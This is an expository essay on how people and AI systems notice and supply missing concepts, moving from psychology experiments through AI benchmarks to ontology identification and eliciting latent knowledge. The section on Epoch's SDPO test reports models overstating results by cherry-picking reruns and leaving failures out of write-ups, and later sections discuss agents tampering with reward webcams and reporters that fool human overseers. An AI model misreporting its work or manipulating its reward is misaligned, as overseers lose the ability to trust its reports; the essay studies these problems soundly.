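Kuhn used this experiment in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* to illustrate how scientists first miss an anomaly, then struggle with it and finally adjust their categories. The comparison is only partly apt, because the students already had the concepts "red" and "spade" and lacked only the expectation that the two could go together. They resemble an agent that gives a hypothesis a very low prior. Such an agent can recover by conditioning, but a caloric theorist could not, because the hypothesis they needed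 was missing.

Clark Chinn and William Brewer classified what people do once they have noticed that data contradict their theory. An astronomer who hears of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit could

- ignore it;
- reject the measurements;
- say that the measurements may or may not be right;
- deny that a theory of gravity has to explain it;
- leave it for later;
- reinterpret it so that it fits Newton's law;
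- add a planet such as Vulcan; or
- give up Newton's law.

Chinn and Brewer proposed seven of these responses in 1993. In 1998 they tested the list on 168 undergraduates, who read a scientific theory, such as one explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, and then data that contradicted it. The students' written reactions fitted the list well once Chinn and Brewer added the third response, uncertainty about whether the data were valid.

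Only the last response abandons the core theory, but the others are not necessarily irrational. For example, proposing another planet was a reasonable response to the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Whether a response is reasonable depends on the person's other credences, which the classification does not record.

### How children learn what "four" means

Children provide the clearest evidence of people acquiring a new concept. Many children aged two and a half can recite the number words up to ten, but give a random handful when someone asks for three toys. Karen Wynn showed in the early 1990s that children learn the meanings of these words in order. They can first give one toy correctly but not two, then learn "two" some months later, and then "three". After about a year, they start to use counting to produce any number they can recite.

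Susan Carey regards learning the counting numbers as a change of concepts, not just the addition of facts. Infants can track up to three or four individual objects and can compare larger collections approximately, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey argues that children first learn the number words as placeholders, a memorised list with an order but hardly any meaning. They then notice that for the small numbers they know, the next word on the list goes with one more object, and they extend the pattern to the rest of the list.

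These placeholders are like Halpern and Piermont's shadow propositions, which stand for claims an agent cannot yet articulate. The child's placeholders are more useful because their order mirrors the structure of the missing concept. Children also have adults who supply the words and demonstrate their use every day, whereas Lavoisier had no older scientists who could teach him the word "entropy".

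The last step may be less sudden than Carey suggests. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner tested 84 children who could already count out sets correctly. Many did not know that each number on the list is exactly one more than the number before it, and those who did often knew it only for small numbers. Children may learn the procedure first and understand the principle behind it gradually.

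*When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how far a change of concepts makes old knowledge useless, and demonstrates it on a simulated agent. The agent learned to navigate a flat world, then had to adapt to either a larger flat world or a three-dimensional one. The researchers compared the time it took with that of an identical agent whose earlier knowledge they had scrambled. If the first agent adapts no faster, they call the experience epistemically transformative. The measure concerns the agent's strategy, since the agent received a complete description of the new world and had only to work out how to act in it. A child has to work out the description as well.

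### Wrong models with plentiful feedback

People can keep a wrong model for a long time even when the evidence against it is in front of them. Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, studied base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a piece of evidence. In their experiment, 15% of projects succeed, and a test gives the right verdict on 80% of projects. Many people say that a project that passes has an 80% chance of success. The correct figure is

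0.15 × 0.8 / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41.

Participants judged 200 projects and learned after each one whether it had succeeded. On average, about 58 of the 200 would pass the test, and about 24 of those would succeed. Someone who believes that 80% of the projects that pass will succeed would expect 46 successes, so the shortfall of 22 is about seven standard deviations. A simple check of the model against the data would have revealed the mistake. The participants' answers had no effect on which projects succeeded, so they could not have obscured the evidence.

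Many participants still stayed well above the correct figure. Another group, who had the same feedback but did not know the 15% or the 80%, came closer. The first group had used the two numbers to calculate a wrong answer, and their confidence in it made them pay less attention to the feedback. Esponda and colleagues found a similar problem in a voting task, where people overlooked that their vote matters only when the others are tied.

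Participants in the first group had all the concepts they needed but combined them wrongly. Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein described a more basic problem in 2014. Most of the Indonesian seaweed farmers they studied did not keep track of the size of the cuttings they grew their seaweed from, although size affects the harvest and many of the farmers had years of experience. The researchers ran trials on the farmers' own plots with cuttings of different sizes, but seeing the harvests did not change what the farmers did. They changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a summary of how size affected their earnings. Earlier seasons could not have taught them this, because they had not recorded the size of their cuttings.

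### Finding the missing hypothesis without help

In most of these experiments, the researchers supply the missing idea by restoring the branch, emptying the second urn or pointing out the size of the cuttings. They measure how people react to a new concept, but provide much less evidence about whether people are ready for one or can find it themselves.

Peter Wason's 1960 rule-discovery task comes closer to testing this. Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase. Most students thought of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two, and proposed sets like 8, 10, 12 that fitted both their idea and the real rule. Only six gave the correct rule at their first attempt. Like the shop owner who charges $5, the others had chosen actions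 whose results their false model predicted correctly.

In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues made Wason's task much easier by telling people that there were two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for sets called MED, and that every set belonged to one or the other. The sets that Wason would have called wrong were now called MED. More than half of the participants found the rule at their first attempt. "MED" contains no more information than "not DAX", but people who had to describe the MED sets looked for examples of them and learned from those examples that their first idea was too narrow.

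Psychologists still disagree about exactly why this works. The participants also already knew what increasing numbers are, so they had to think of a familiar idea rather than invent a new one. An experiment this short could not easily test the invention of a concept like entropy, which took physicists decades.

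## How AI systems notice and supply missing concepts

In Wason's task, people had to suspect their own rule before they would look for another. An AI system that lacks a concept also has to notice that its predictions fail and then find a better concept, and it can do one without the other. It may detect the failure but have no alternative, or state a doubt and carry on as before.

### Repairing an ontology after a failed plan

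Researchers at the University of Edinburgh built early programs to notice and supply missing concepts. McNeill and Bundy's *Dynamic, automatic, first-order ontology repair by diagnosis of failed plan execution* describes one of them, ORS, which repairs the ontology of a planning agent. The agent relies on services from other agents, and it has a rule for each service that lists the service's required conditions and effects. If another agent refuses a request that meets all the listed conditions, something is wrong with the rule.

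For example, an agent that wants a train ticket might record its money as has(agent, 100). The ticket service asks whether has(agent, 100, dollars) is true, which the agent did not expect. A suitable repair adds a third argument, for the currency, to the agent's predicate, and the agent can then plan again. ORS can revise beliefs, but it more often changes the language itself, by altering how many arguments a predicate takes, what types they have or how many predicates there are. It does not need full access to the other agent's ontology, but the other agent must already have the better concept.

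Agents can also repair the translations between their vocabularies. Gutsche, in *A Closure-Based Semantics for Inconsistency Tolerant Agents*, cites experiments in which agents revised these translations whenever communication failed. With one revision method, the agents always ended up with a consistent set of translations.

Physicists have no better-informed agent to talk to. Chan, Lehmann and Bundy, in *GALILEO*, describe a system that looks for conflicts between logical theories, with some help from a user, and applies stock repair plans. One plan, "Where's My Stuff?", deals with a quantity whose predicted and observed values differ. It splits the quantity in two:

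total = visible + invisible.

Stars far from the centre of a galaxy orbit faster than the visible matter can explain. The mass needed to hold a star in its orbit grows with the square of its speed, so if a star moves twice as fast as expected, there must be four times the visible mass inside its orbit. Physicists explain the difference by proposing invisible matter, called dark matter, which in this case would make up three quarters of the total.

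The same plan would have added the planet Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit. Another of the group's plans effectively changes the law by making a supposed constant depend on something else. The conflict alone does not determine which plan to use, so the system needs further evidence to choose between the new concepts it can propose.

### An agent that asks what it is missing

Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, built an agent that learns new variables and actions while it works. Their main example is a barley farmer who knows about grain, fertiliser, soil and rain, but has never heard of fungus or fungicide. The agent repeats the following steps:

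1. It observes the conditions and acts. It chooses the action it thinks best 70% of the time and a random one otherwise, then records the outcome and the reward.
2. It looks for two trials that match on everything it believes the reward depends on but that brought different rewards. Such a pair proves that the reward depends on something else.
3. If it finds a pair, it asks an expert what else it cares about. The expert answers truthfully and uses at most one term that is new to the agent, such as "fungus".
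4. It adds the new variable to its model and extends its old credences to cover it.
5. It throws away its records of past trials, because it cannot tell whether they involved fungus. It keeps the probabilities it learned from them, but gives them only the weight of 20 trials.
6. It works out its best policy again, and observes the new variable from then on.

The extension in step 4 follows reverse Bayesianism. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.8 that grain and fertiliser both directly affect the yield, and 0.2 that only fertiliser does. When it hears of fungus, it moves a tenth of each credence to a version in which fungus matters too. The credences become 0.72 and 0.18 without fungus, and 0.08 and 0.02 with it, so the ratio within each pair is still 4 to 1.

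The expert also volunteers advice after the agent makes a run of poor decisions, and the agent can learn of new actions this way, such as spraying pesticide. If two pieces of advice seem to contradict each other, the agent infers that the circumstances differed in a way it could not see and asks what the difference was.

Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems, each with 21 yes-or-no variables and rewards between 0 and 50. The agent began with only two of the variables and learned from 3,000 trials and messages. The table shows how far each version's average reward per decision still fell short of the best possible policy's at the end. It covers the problems on which the standard agent did best and worst.

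| Agent | Best problem | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never adds a variable | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Adds variables but resets its credences each time | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Adds variables and keeps its old ratios (standard) | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Keeping the old ratios clearly helped here, but random problems suit that rule because nothing in their design makes a new variable tend to overturn earlier comparisons the way the second tenant does in Mahtani's example.

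The agent detects its own ignorance, but an expert who knows the true model supplies every new concept, so the agent resembles Carey's children more than Lavoisier. Its test for ignorance assumes that rewards contain no noise. If barley prices varied at random, two identical harvests could bring different rewards even though the agent had overlooked nothing. Innes and colleagues also assume that the agent's first vocabulary is incomplete but never wrong, so the agent only adds variables and would never discard a mistaken one such as caloric.

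### Questions without a right answer on the list

Language models already have words for most human concepts, so researchers usually test whether they notice that the right answer is missing. In 2025 Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 68 medical exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for o3-mini, which both reason at length before they answer, and by 26 to 38 points for four other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often spread their confidence over the remaining options, as the students did when they saw a fault tree with missing branches, although the models, unlike the students, had an explicit reminder that the list might be incomplete.

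The reasoning models lost least in these results, but training for reasoning can also make models less likely to say that a question has no answer. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench in 2025 from 20 sets of questions, many of which have no answer because a fact is unknown, a detail is missing or a premise is false. Fine-tuning for reasoning reduced the tendency to abstain by 24% on average across the models they compared. One likely explanation is that developers often reward only correct final answers in such training, so a model gets no reward for saying there is no answer. The same training helps when "none of the other answers" is one of the options, because the model can work through the others and reject them.

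A model may also notice the problem without acting on it. In 2025, Chenrui Fan and colleagues deleted a necessary premise from mathematical problems. Reasoning models often wrote early on that something seemed to be missing, but then continued for much longer than they did on complete problems, and many still gave an answer. These models would seem good at detecting missing information if judged by how often they expressed doubt, but bad at it if judged by their final answers. Final answers matter more for an agent that has to act.

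These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are poor estimates of how current models would do. In more recent research tasks, though, models still express doubts that their actions don't reflect.

### Rules that change, and rules nobody states

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and is told only "right" or "wrong". After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without notice. People with damage to the frontal lobes often keep sorting by the old rule. In 2025 Guangfu Hao and colleagues gave the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given the cards in words and asked to reason step by step, the models switched rules as well as people or better, but their performance depended heavily on the format and the prompt. The test scores what a model does, not the doubts it states, but a model that drops one rule only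 has to choose between two other familiar ones.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that appeared in March 2026, as a set of interactive environments "with no stated rules or goal". A system has to act, see what changes, and work out both the rules and what counts as winning. Its score depends on how efficiently it does so. The outlet Machine Heart reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, although people had solved all 135 environments.

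Later models did far better, and their scores varied greatly with the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Keeps reasoning and condenses the history | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard, which lets the model keep notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | 99.9% |
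| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's adapter | 100% |

The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol come from MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) and cover the benchmark's public environments. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, and eventually its older actions too. A model may then see a surprising result but no longer have the hypothesis it contradicts. The food inspector needed her raw strip results for a similar reason.

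ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7% score, achieved on non-public environments at a cost of $26,000. The 99.9% score comes from Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. That title overstates the harness's role, because the same model played in both cases, but the 37-point gap shows that neither score measures the model alone.

The best models can, with a suitable harness, discard a failed idea about an unfamiliar game and find one that works. Chollet designed the ARC tests to depend on notions that young children have, such as objects, shapes and goals. The models therefore had to combine old concepts into new rules, as people do in these games.

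### Altered laws of physics

A language model can recite Newton's law of gravity, so asking it to rediscover the law would mostly test its memory. NewtonBench, which Tianshi Zheng and colleagues published in October 2025, avoids this by changing the laws. It has 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. In each task, the model chooses experiments in a simulated world, sees the measurements and must state the law that holds there. For example, gravity might weaken with the 1.5 power of distance instead of the square.

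A model that relied on its textbooks would keep the old law and fail. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the strongest could often propose a correct new law, but did worse when the system was complicated or the measurements contained even a little noise. Giving the stronger models a tool for running code sometimes made them worse. They stopped exploring sooner and used the tool to refine a formula that was only good enough. Ba's agent, which never experiments, has a related weakness. The strongest model tested, GPT-5, is now several generations old, so current models may well do better.

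The altered laws still relate familiar quantities such as mass, distance and force. In terms of the coin examples, the model has to find a missing value or formula that it already has the words to state. In a harder version, the results would depend on a property that physics has no name for and the model can't measure directly. The model would have to infer from its failed predictions that the property exists, as Clausius and others did for entropy.

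### Inventing a training method

Research on AI itself offers a more realistic test, because researchers keep publishing ideas that existing models cannot have seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI that uses one such idea, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

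On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. Its method also slowed training, and at equal running times the part that counted achieved only 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best, which makes a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average even if the method does nothing. The models' transcripts show that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them. Both models had also recognised that their ideas were not working, but left this and the evidence for it out of their conclusions.

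The low scores reflect difficulty in carrying out the idea as well as failure to think of it. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch had finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. The test also covers only one invention, which combines known techniques. Researchers already trained models on other models' outputs and on feedback about mistakes. Fable 5 and Sol missed a useful combination of existing concepts, which is weaker evidence about whether they could form a new one.

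Two other case studies provide similar evidence. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the main questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. Newer models have not entirely closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks in November, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

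Models do much better when each attempt gets a quick and reliable score. The company Prime Intellect had 18 models try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in fewer steps. The starting point was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closes 82% of the gap. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

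Some human contributions to the same kind of contest were more original. *An apple picking model for AI R and D* gives the example of Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's weights during training, which cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. It contrasts Muon with an AI system's improvement to low-level code used in predicting protein structures. The AI's code ran more than 15% faster than the best human version, though the experts who had set the task said its strategy was similar to what people already did, "but executed better". The difference is one of degree, as AI systems are sometimes credited with original work too. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* credits Fable 5 with real innovations in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made shallow changes. Most human research doesn't introduce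 new concepts either, so a fair comparison would count how often people introduce them with the same time and computing power.

### Do new proofs need new concepts?

AI has made much faster progress in mathematics than these research tests suggest. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Both were searches within existing concepts, because a program could check each candidate and the goal was a smaller or larger number. AI systems have since settled far more famous open problems, for which no such score was available to measure progress.

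Proving an old conjecture may require new concepts, even though its statement uses only old ones. For centuries, mathematicians had asked which polynomial equations they could solve with arithmetic and roots. Around 1830, Évariste Galois answered by studying groups of permutations of an equation's solutions. When an AI system proves a hard theorem, we cannot tell from the proof's correctness alone whether the system introduced a new concept or combined known techniques with more persistence and wider knowledge of the literature than any person has.

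Even a new mathematical concept differs from what the caloric theorist lacked. A mathematical definition abbreviates something that one could already write out in full. Galois's groups are collections of rearrangements that obey certain conditions, and an earlier mathematician could have stated those conditions without knowing why they mattered. So a system that works in a standard formal language already has the new concept in its hypothesis space, in principle, and has to find which of the countless possible definitions is useful. Lavoisier could not have reached the modern theory of heat just by adding definitions, because he would first have had to give up the conservation of caloric.

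Mathematics also gives an agent a clear signal of failure. A proof checker rejects a faulty step immediately, whereas Epoch's agents had to judge noisy results from expensive training runs and could mislead themselves or their readers by picking the best ones. This difference may explain much of the gap between AI's record in mathematics and in open-ended research, regardless of how difficult the concepts are.

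## Translating a goal into a new ontology

An agent that adopts a better model of the world can lose track of its goal. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum mechanics, its new model may not have atoms among its basic objects, and the definition then applies to nothing. De Blanc (2011) introduces the problem with a similar example in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. A utility function gives a number to each state in the agent's model. When the agent replaces the model, the old function gives no number to the new states. The agent can still predict the results of its actions, but it can't rank them.

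### Matching two models by their structure

De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into the old ontology and give it the value of its translation. If φ(r | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state r, then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U_old(r).

To find φ, de Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. Each model specifies how every action changes the state and what the agent's sensors show in each state. The available actions and sensor readings stay the same when the agent changes models, so they connect the two. The method works as follows:

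1. For each action x, write the model's predictions as a matrix Tˣ. Each column gives the probabilities of the next state from one starting state. Write the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state as a matrix A. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁.
2. Choose a random map φ from new states to old ones, and a random map ψ from old states to new ones.
3. Test how well each model simulates the other. To simulate the new model, translate a new state with φ, predict with the old model and translate the result back with ψ. Then do the reverse.
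4. Test whether translation preserves what the agent would see, so that A₀φ is close to A₁ and A₁ψ is close to A₀.
5. Change φ and ψ in small steps to reduce the total error, which is

Σ [D(T₁ˣ, ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ, φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁, A₀φ) + D(A₀, A₁ψ),

where the sum runs over the actions and D adds up the KL divergences between matching columns. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra matrix in each sensor term, which makes the dimensions disagree, but his description in words gives this version.

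The calculation does not use the names of the states. De Blanc wanted a map that depends only on structure, so that models differing only in their labels match perfectly and similar models match almost perfectly.

### A corridor with an extra cell

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

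The search found several solutions from random starting points. The map below is from the best of ten runs. Each column shows how one new cell translates into the old ones.

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

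Each row gives the new values for the goal of standing in the corresponding old cell. The bottom row is for the goal "stand at the right end", so the agent goes to the new fifth cell, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows that stopping one step short might be just about plausible, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

The map works less well for a goal that de Blanc does not discuss, "stand in the third cell". The new third cell gets a value of about 0.5 and the new fourth cell gets 1, so the agent goes to the fourth. In the old corridor, the third cell was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, these descriptions fit different cells, and the cell that fits the second description gets the higher value. If the programmers chose the third cell because there is a charging socket two steps from the left end, the agent will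 stand in the wrong place.

The map favours the new fourth cell because a step right from it leads to the right end, as did a step right from the old third cell. The new third cell is two steps from both ends, and no old cell was, so the search splits it between two old cells that both fit poorly. With the published maps, the old model gives a probability of only 0.36 that a step right from the new third cell leads to the fourth, although it always does. The value of 0.5 is therefore an average over two poor translations and does not reflect doubt about where the agent is standing.

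An agent cannot determine what the programmers meant from structure alone, because the old utility function gave the same values under both descriptions. If the agent had also stored the reason for its goal, it could look for the socket.

Ignoring labels can cause a worse failure. Suppose both ontologies contain the states "real diamond" and "perfect fake", which look the same, and no available action can change either state or tell them apart. Matching each state with its namesake gives zero error, but so does matching "real diamond" with "perfect fake" and vice versa, so an agent that wanted a real diamond could come to want a fake one.

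De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. *Extension & Universality* (2015) proposes a reasonable standard for such methods: where the old concepts work well, new ones should extend the agent's knowledge without invalidating it, as modern physics leaves classical mechanics intact at moderate scales. The corridor translation meets this standard at the two ends, where the sensors identify the cells, but not in the middle.

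### Goals about sensory input

An agent can avoid translating its goal if the goal refers only to what it senses, because its possible sensory inputs do not change with its model. Hutter's AIXI, for example, maximises the numbers that arrive through a reward channel. De Blanc rejects this approach because programmers care about changes in the world, and the reward is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

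Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. If its goal is to see pictures of diamonds through a webcam, it can succeed by taking control of the webcam instead of making diamonds. Ontology identification is the problem of specifying a goal about diamonds so that it still refers to diamonds when the agent's model of the world changes in ways its programmers did not foresee.

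A commenter on the Arbital page defends a less direct use of perception, in which an agent could learn from experience what a word like "programmer" refers to and would update those beliefs as its model of physics changed. The commenter thinks the diamond problem seems hard mainly because the goal is so simple that people are tempted to write its definition into a fixed model of the world. This is a good argument against defining diamonds by hand, but the agent still has to learn that "diamond" refers to the stones and not to whatever produces convincing pictures of them, and the two look the same in the data.

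*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* looks for a middle course, with rewards that depend on things the agent can't observe directly. Its different kind of reward function avoids de Blanc's translation problem but needs extra assumptions, without which the agent could not learn to do well.

### The agent that believes only in atoms

Programmers could also keep the goal in the old ontology and restrict the agent to that ontology. Arbital describes a hypothetical version of AIXI whose hypotheses are all universes of classical atoms, as physicists might have described them around 1900. Each atom has a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. Because every hypothesis uses this format, the agent can always evaluate its goal.

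The real universe is not in the agent's hypothesis space, so the agent has to explain quantum experiments with classical atoms. According to Arbital, the simplest such explanation would probably be a huge computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and nobody knows what it would do to achieve this.

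Arbital describes this agent as caring only about fundamental carbon. It would behave the same way if it believed in quantum universes but gave them all the same utility. Suppose it assigned a credence of 0.999 to a quantum universe, where every outcome is worth zero, and 0.001 to the atomic computer. Making a million tonnes of ordinary diamond would add nothing to its expected utility. The agent would prefer an action that would create one gram of diamond outside the computer if the computer existed, because that action would add 0.001 grams.

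Unlike de Blanc's agent, this one never replaces its ontology. It sees nothing wrong and has no reason to ask for help. Arbital adds that programmers should not assume today's physics is safe to build in, because the account of matter as quantum fields is less than a century old.

### What counts as carbon

Most people would want the diamond-making agent to learn nuclear physics and conclude that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus and its electrons. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says nobody has a formula for it. An agent would probably need one long before it discovered new physics, because it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds within the physics it already had. A practical agent would also use several levels of description, thinking of wings when it designs an aeroplane and atoms when it does chemistry, so its goal would have to apply across levels.

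Rebinding can also require decisions about value. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. The old goal left open whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because the atomic model had no neutrons. Half the carbon in such a diamond would also decay into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Whether this matters depends on why somebody wanted diamonds. Arbital compares the question to whether chimpanzees count as persons, which people can disagree about even when they agree on all the facts about chimpanzee brains.

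Field's treatment of Newton's "mass" suggests a cautious policy of taking only actions that are good under every reasonable translation. The agent could make diamonds from ordinary carbon and leave carbon-14 alone. But this policy does not help the agent that wants to stand in the third cell, because no cell fits both translations.

The agent could instead ask its programmers, but Arbital points out that its definition of "programmer" must also work in the new ontology. If its instructions describe programmers as made of carbon atoms, it may be unable to find any once it models the universe as quantum fields.

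Arbital also suggests restricting the agent to models that people can search, and then looking for a structure that matches a description. To find diamond, for instance, a program could look for units of one kind that each bond to four others in a tetrahedral pattern. The description has to be detailed enough to exclude silicon crystals, which have the same pattern. The program could instead look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Both approaches work only if the model contains something that corresponds to a diamond in a form the program can find.

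### Learning the goal from past behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring an agent's goal from its actions. An agent could apply it to its own past actions and look for the utility function over the new ontology's states that best explains them.

The corridor example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agent wanted to stand in the third cell while it still believed there were four. From the left end, it took two steps right and stopped in what it now knows is the third of five cells. From the right end, it took one step left and stopped in the fourth. If it always started from the left, its record points to the third cell, the opposite of what de Blanc's map suggests. If it sometimes started from each end, its record shows it stopping in two different cells.

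The agent could infer that it values both cells equally. To work out that one of the stops was a mistake, it would have to remember that it used to believe the corridor had four cells, and it would still need to decide what "the third cell" should now mean. So the method does not avoid the translation problem, although the record can supply evidence that the utility function lacks. For example, if the agent had recharged on one of its visits, it would know which cell has the socket.

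*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem about a similar inference, which has the same limitation. If an agent responds nearly optimally to many changes in its environment, an observer who knows its utility function can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to it. To infer the utility function from behaviour, the observer must instead know how the agent modelled the world. An observer who knows neither may find several combinations of utility function and world model that explain the same actions.

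*Ontology, lost purposes, and instrumental goals* suggests using an agent's intermediate goals, which may refer to the physical world more reliably than its final goal does. An agent that builds a helper to protect it has to give the helper a good definition of what to protect, or the helper will fail, so these goals could provide well-tested definitions. But the definitions would cover only what the agent needed for its own purposes. For example, an agent can protect itself without settling whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

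### Getting answers in human concepts

One could ask an AI system questions and have it answer in human terms, instead of translating a human goal into the system's ontology. A plan would then be acceptable only if the system answered "yes" to a question such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Paul Christiano founded, calls the problem of getting such answers "eliciting latent knowledge". *ARC's first technical report* identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

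*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that protects a diamond. A neural network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system carries out plans whose videos look good. Some of these plans may let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state, even though the video does not show it.

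The developers add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. It could learn to do either of two things:

- A **direct translator** works out what the predictor's state implies about the diamond. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. This is the role of φ in de Blanc's method.
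- A **human simulator** uses only the forecast video and the actions, and gives the answer that a person would reach after seeing them.

The translator and the human simulator both give the right answer in every training case, so training does not favor the translator. They differ when a plan would fool people, which is when the answer matters most. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes.

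### Better data and the missing diamond

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method with no conceivable failure. They first try to improve the data by having the vault's operator tamper with the vault in ways that fool other people and then label those cases correctly. But a reporter could still get these cases right by simulating an ideally careful observer, who would check for every trick a person could have thought of. That reporter would fail on tricks that rely on physics nobody knows.

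AI assistants could help people learn that physics. However, training a neural network may take fewer resources than gaining the same predictive knowledge through science that people can follow. The predictor could therefore remain more accurate than anything the assistants can explain with similar resources.

Finally, people could adopt whatever model predicts best, even if they could not have discovered it by ordinary research. The best model might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People could then predict the camera's output but could not say whether the diamond was safe, which is de Blanc's problem with people in the agent's position.

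Christiano and colleagues think a clean difference in physics, such as one side using atoms and the other strings, is a useful illustration but unlikely to occur. They worry more about a network whose internal concepts are so messy that people would not recognise them as concepts. They are unsure whether such mismatches make up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Penalties that favour translation

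Another approach is to penalise features that a human simulator is likely to have. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for such ideas, and its *ELK prize results* discusses one that rewards reporters for varied answers. The table lists it with four penalties from the 2021 report.

| What training would penalise | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world | With a very large predictor, translation may be more complex still |
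| Computing time | A translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions | Human reasoning may be quick to simulate in the training cases |
| Reliance on the predictor's last steps | A simulator needs the finished video | A reporter can answer as soon as it is clear what people will believe |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits the details of one predictor | A simulator can check for that predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
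| Predictable answers | A simulator ignores facts that the video does not show | A reporter can use those facts as random numbers to pick a story that fits the video |

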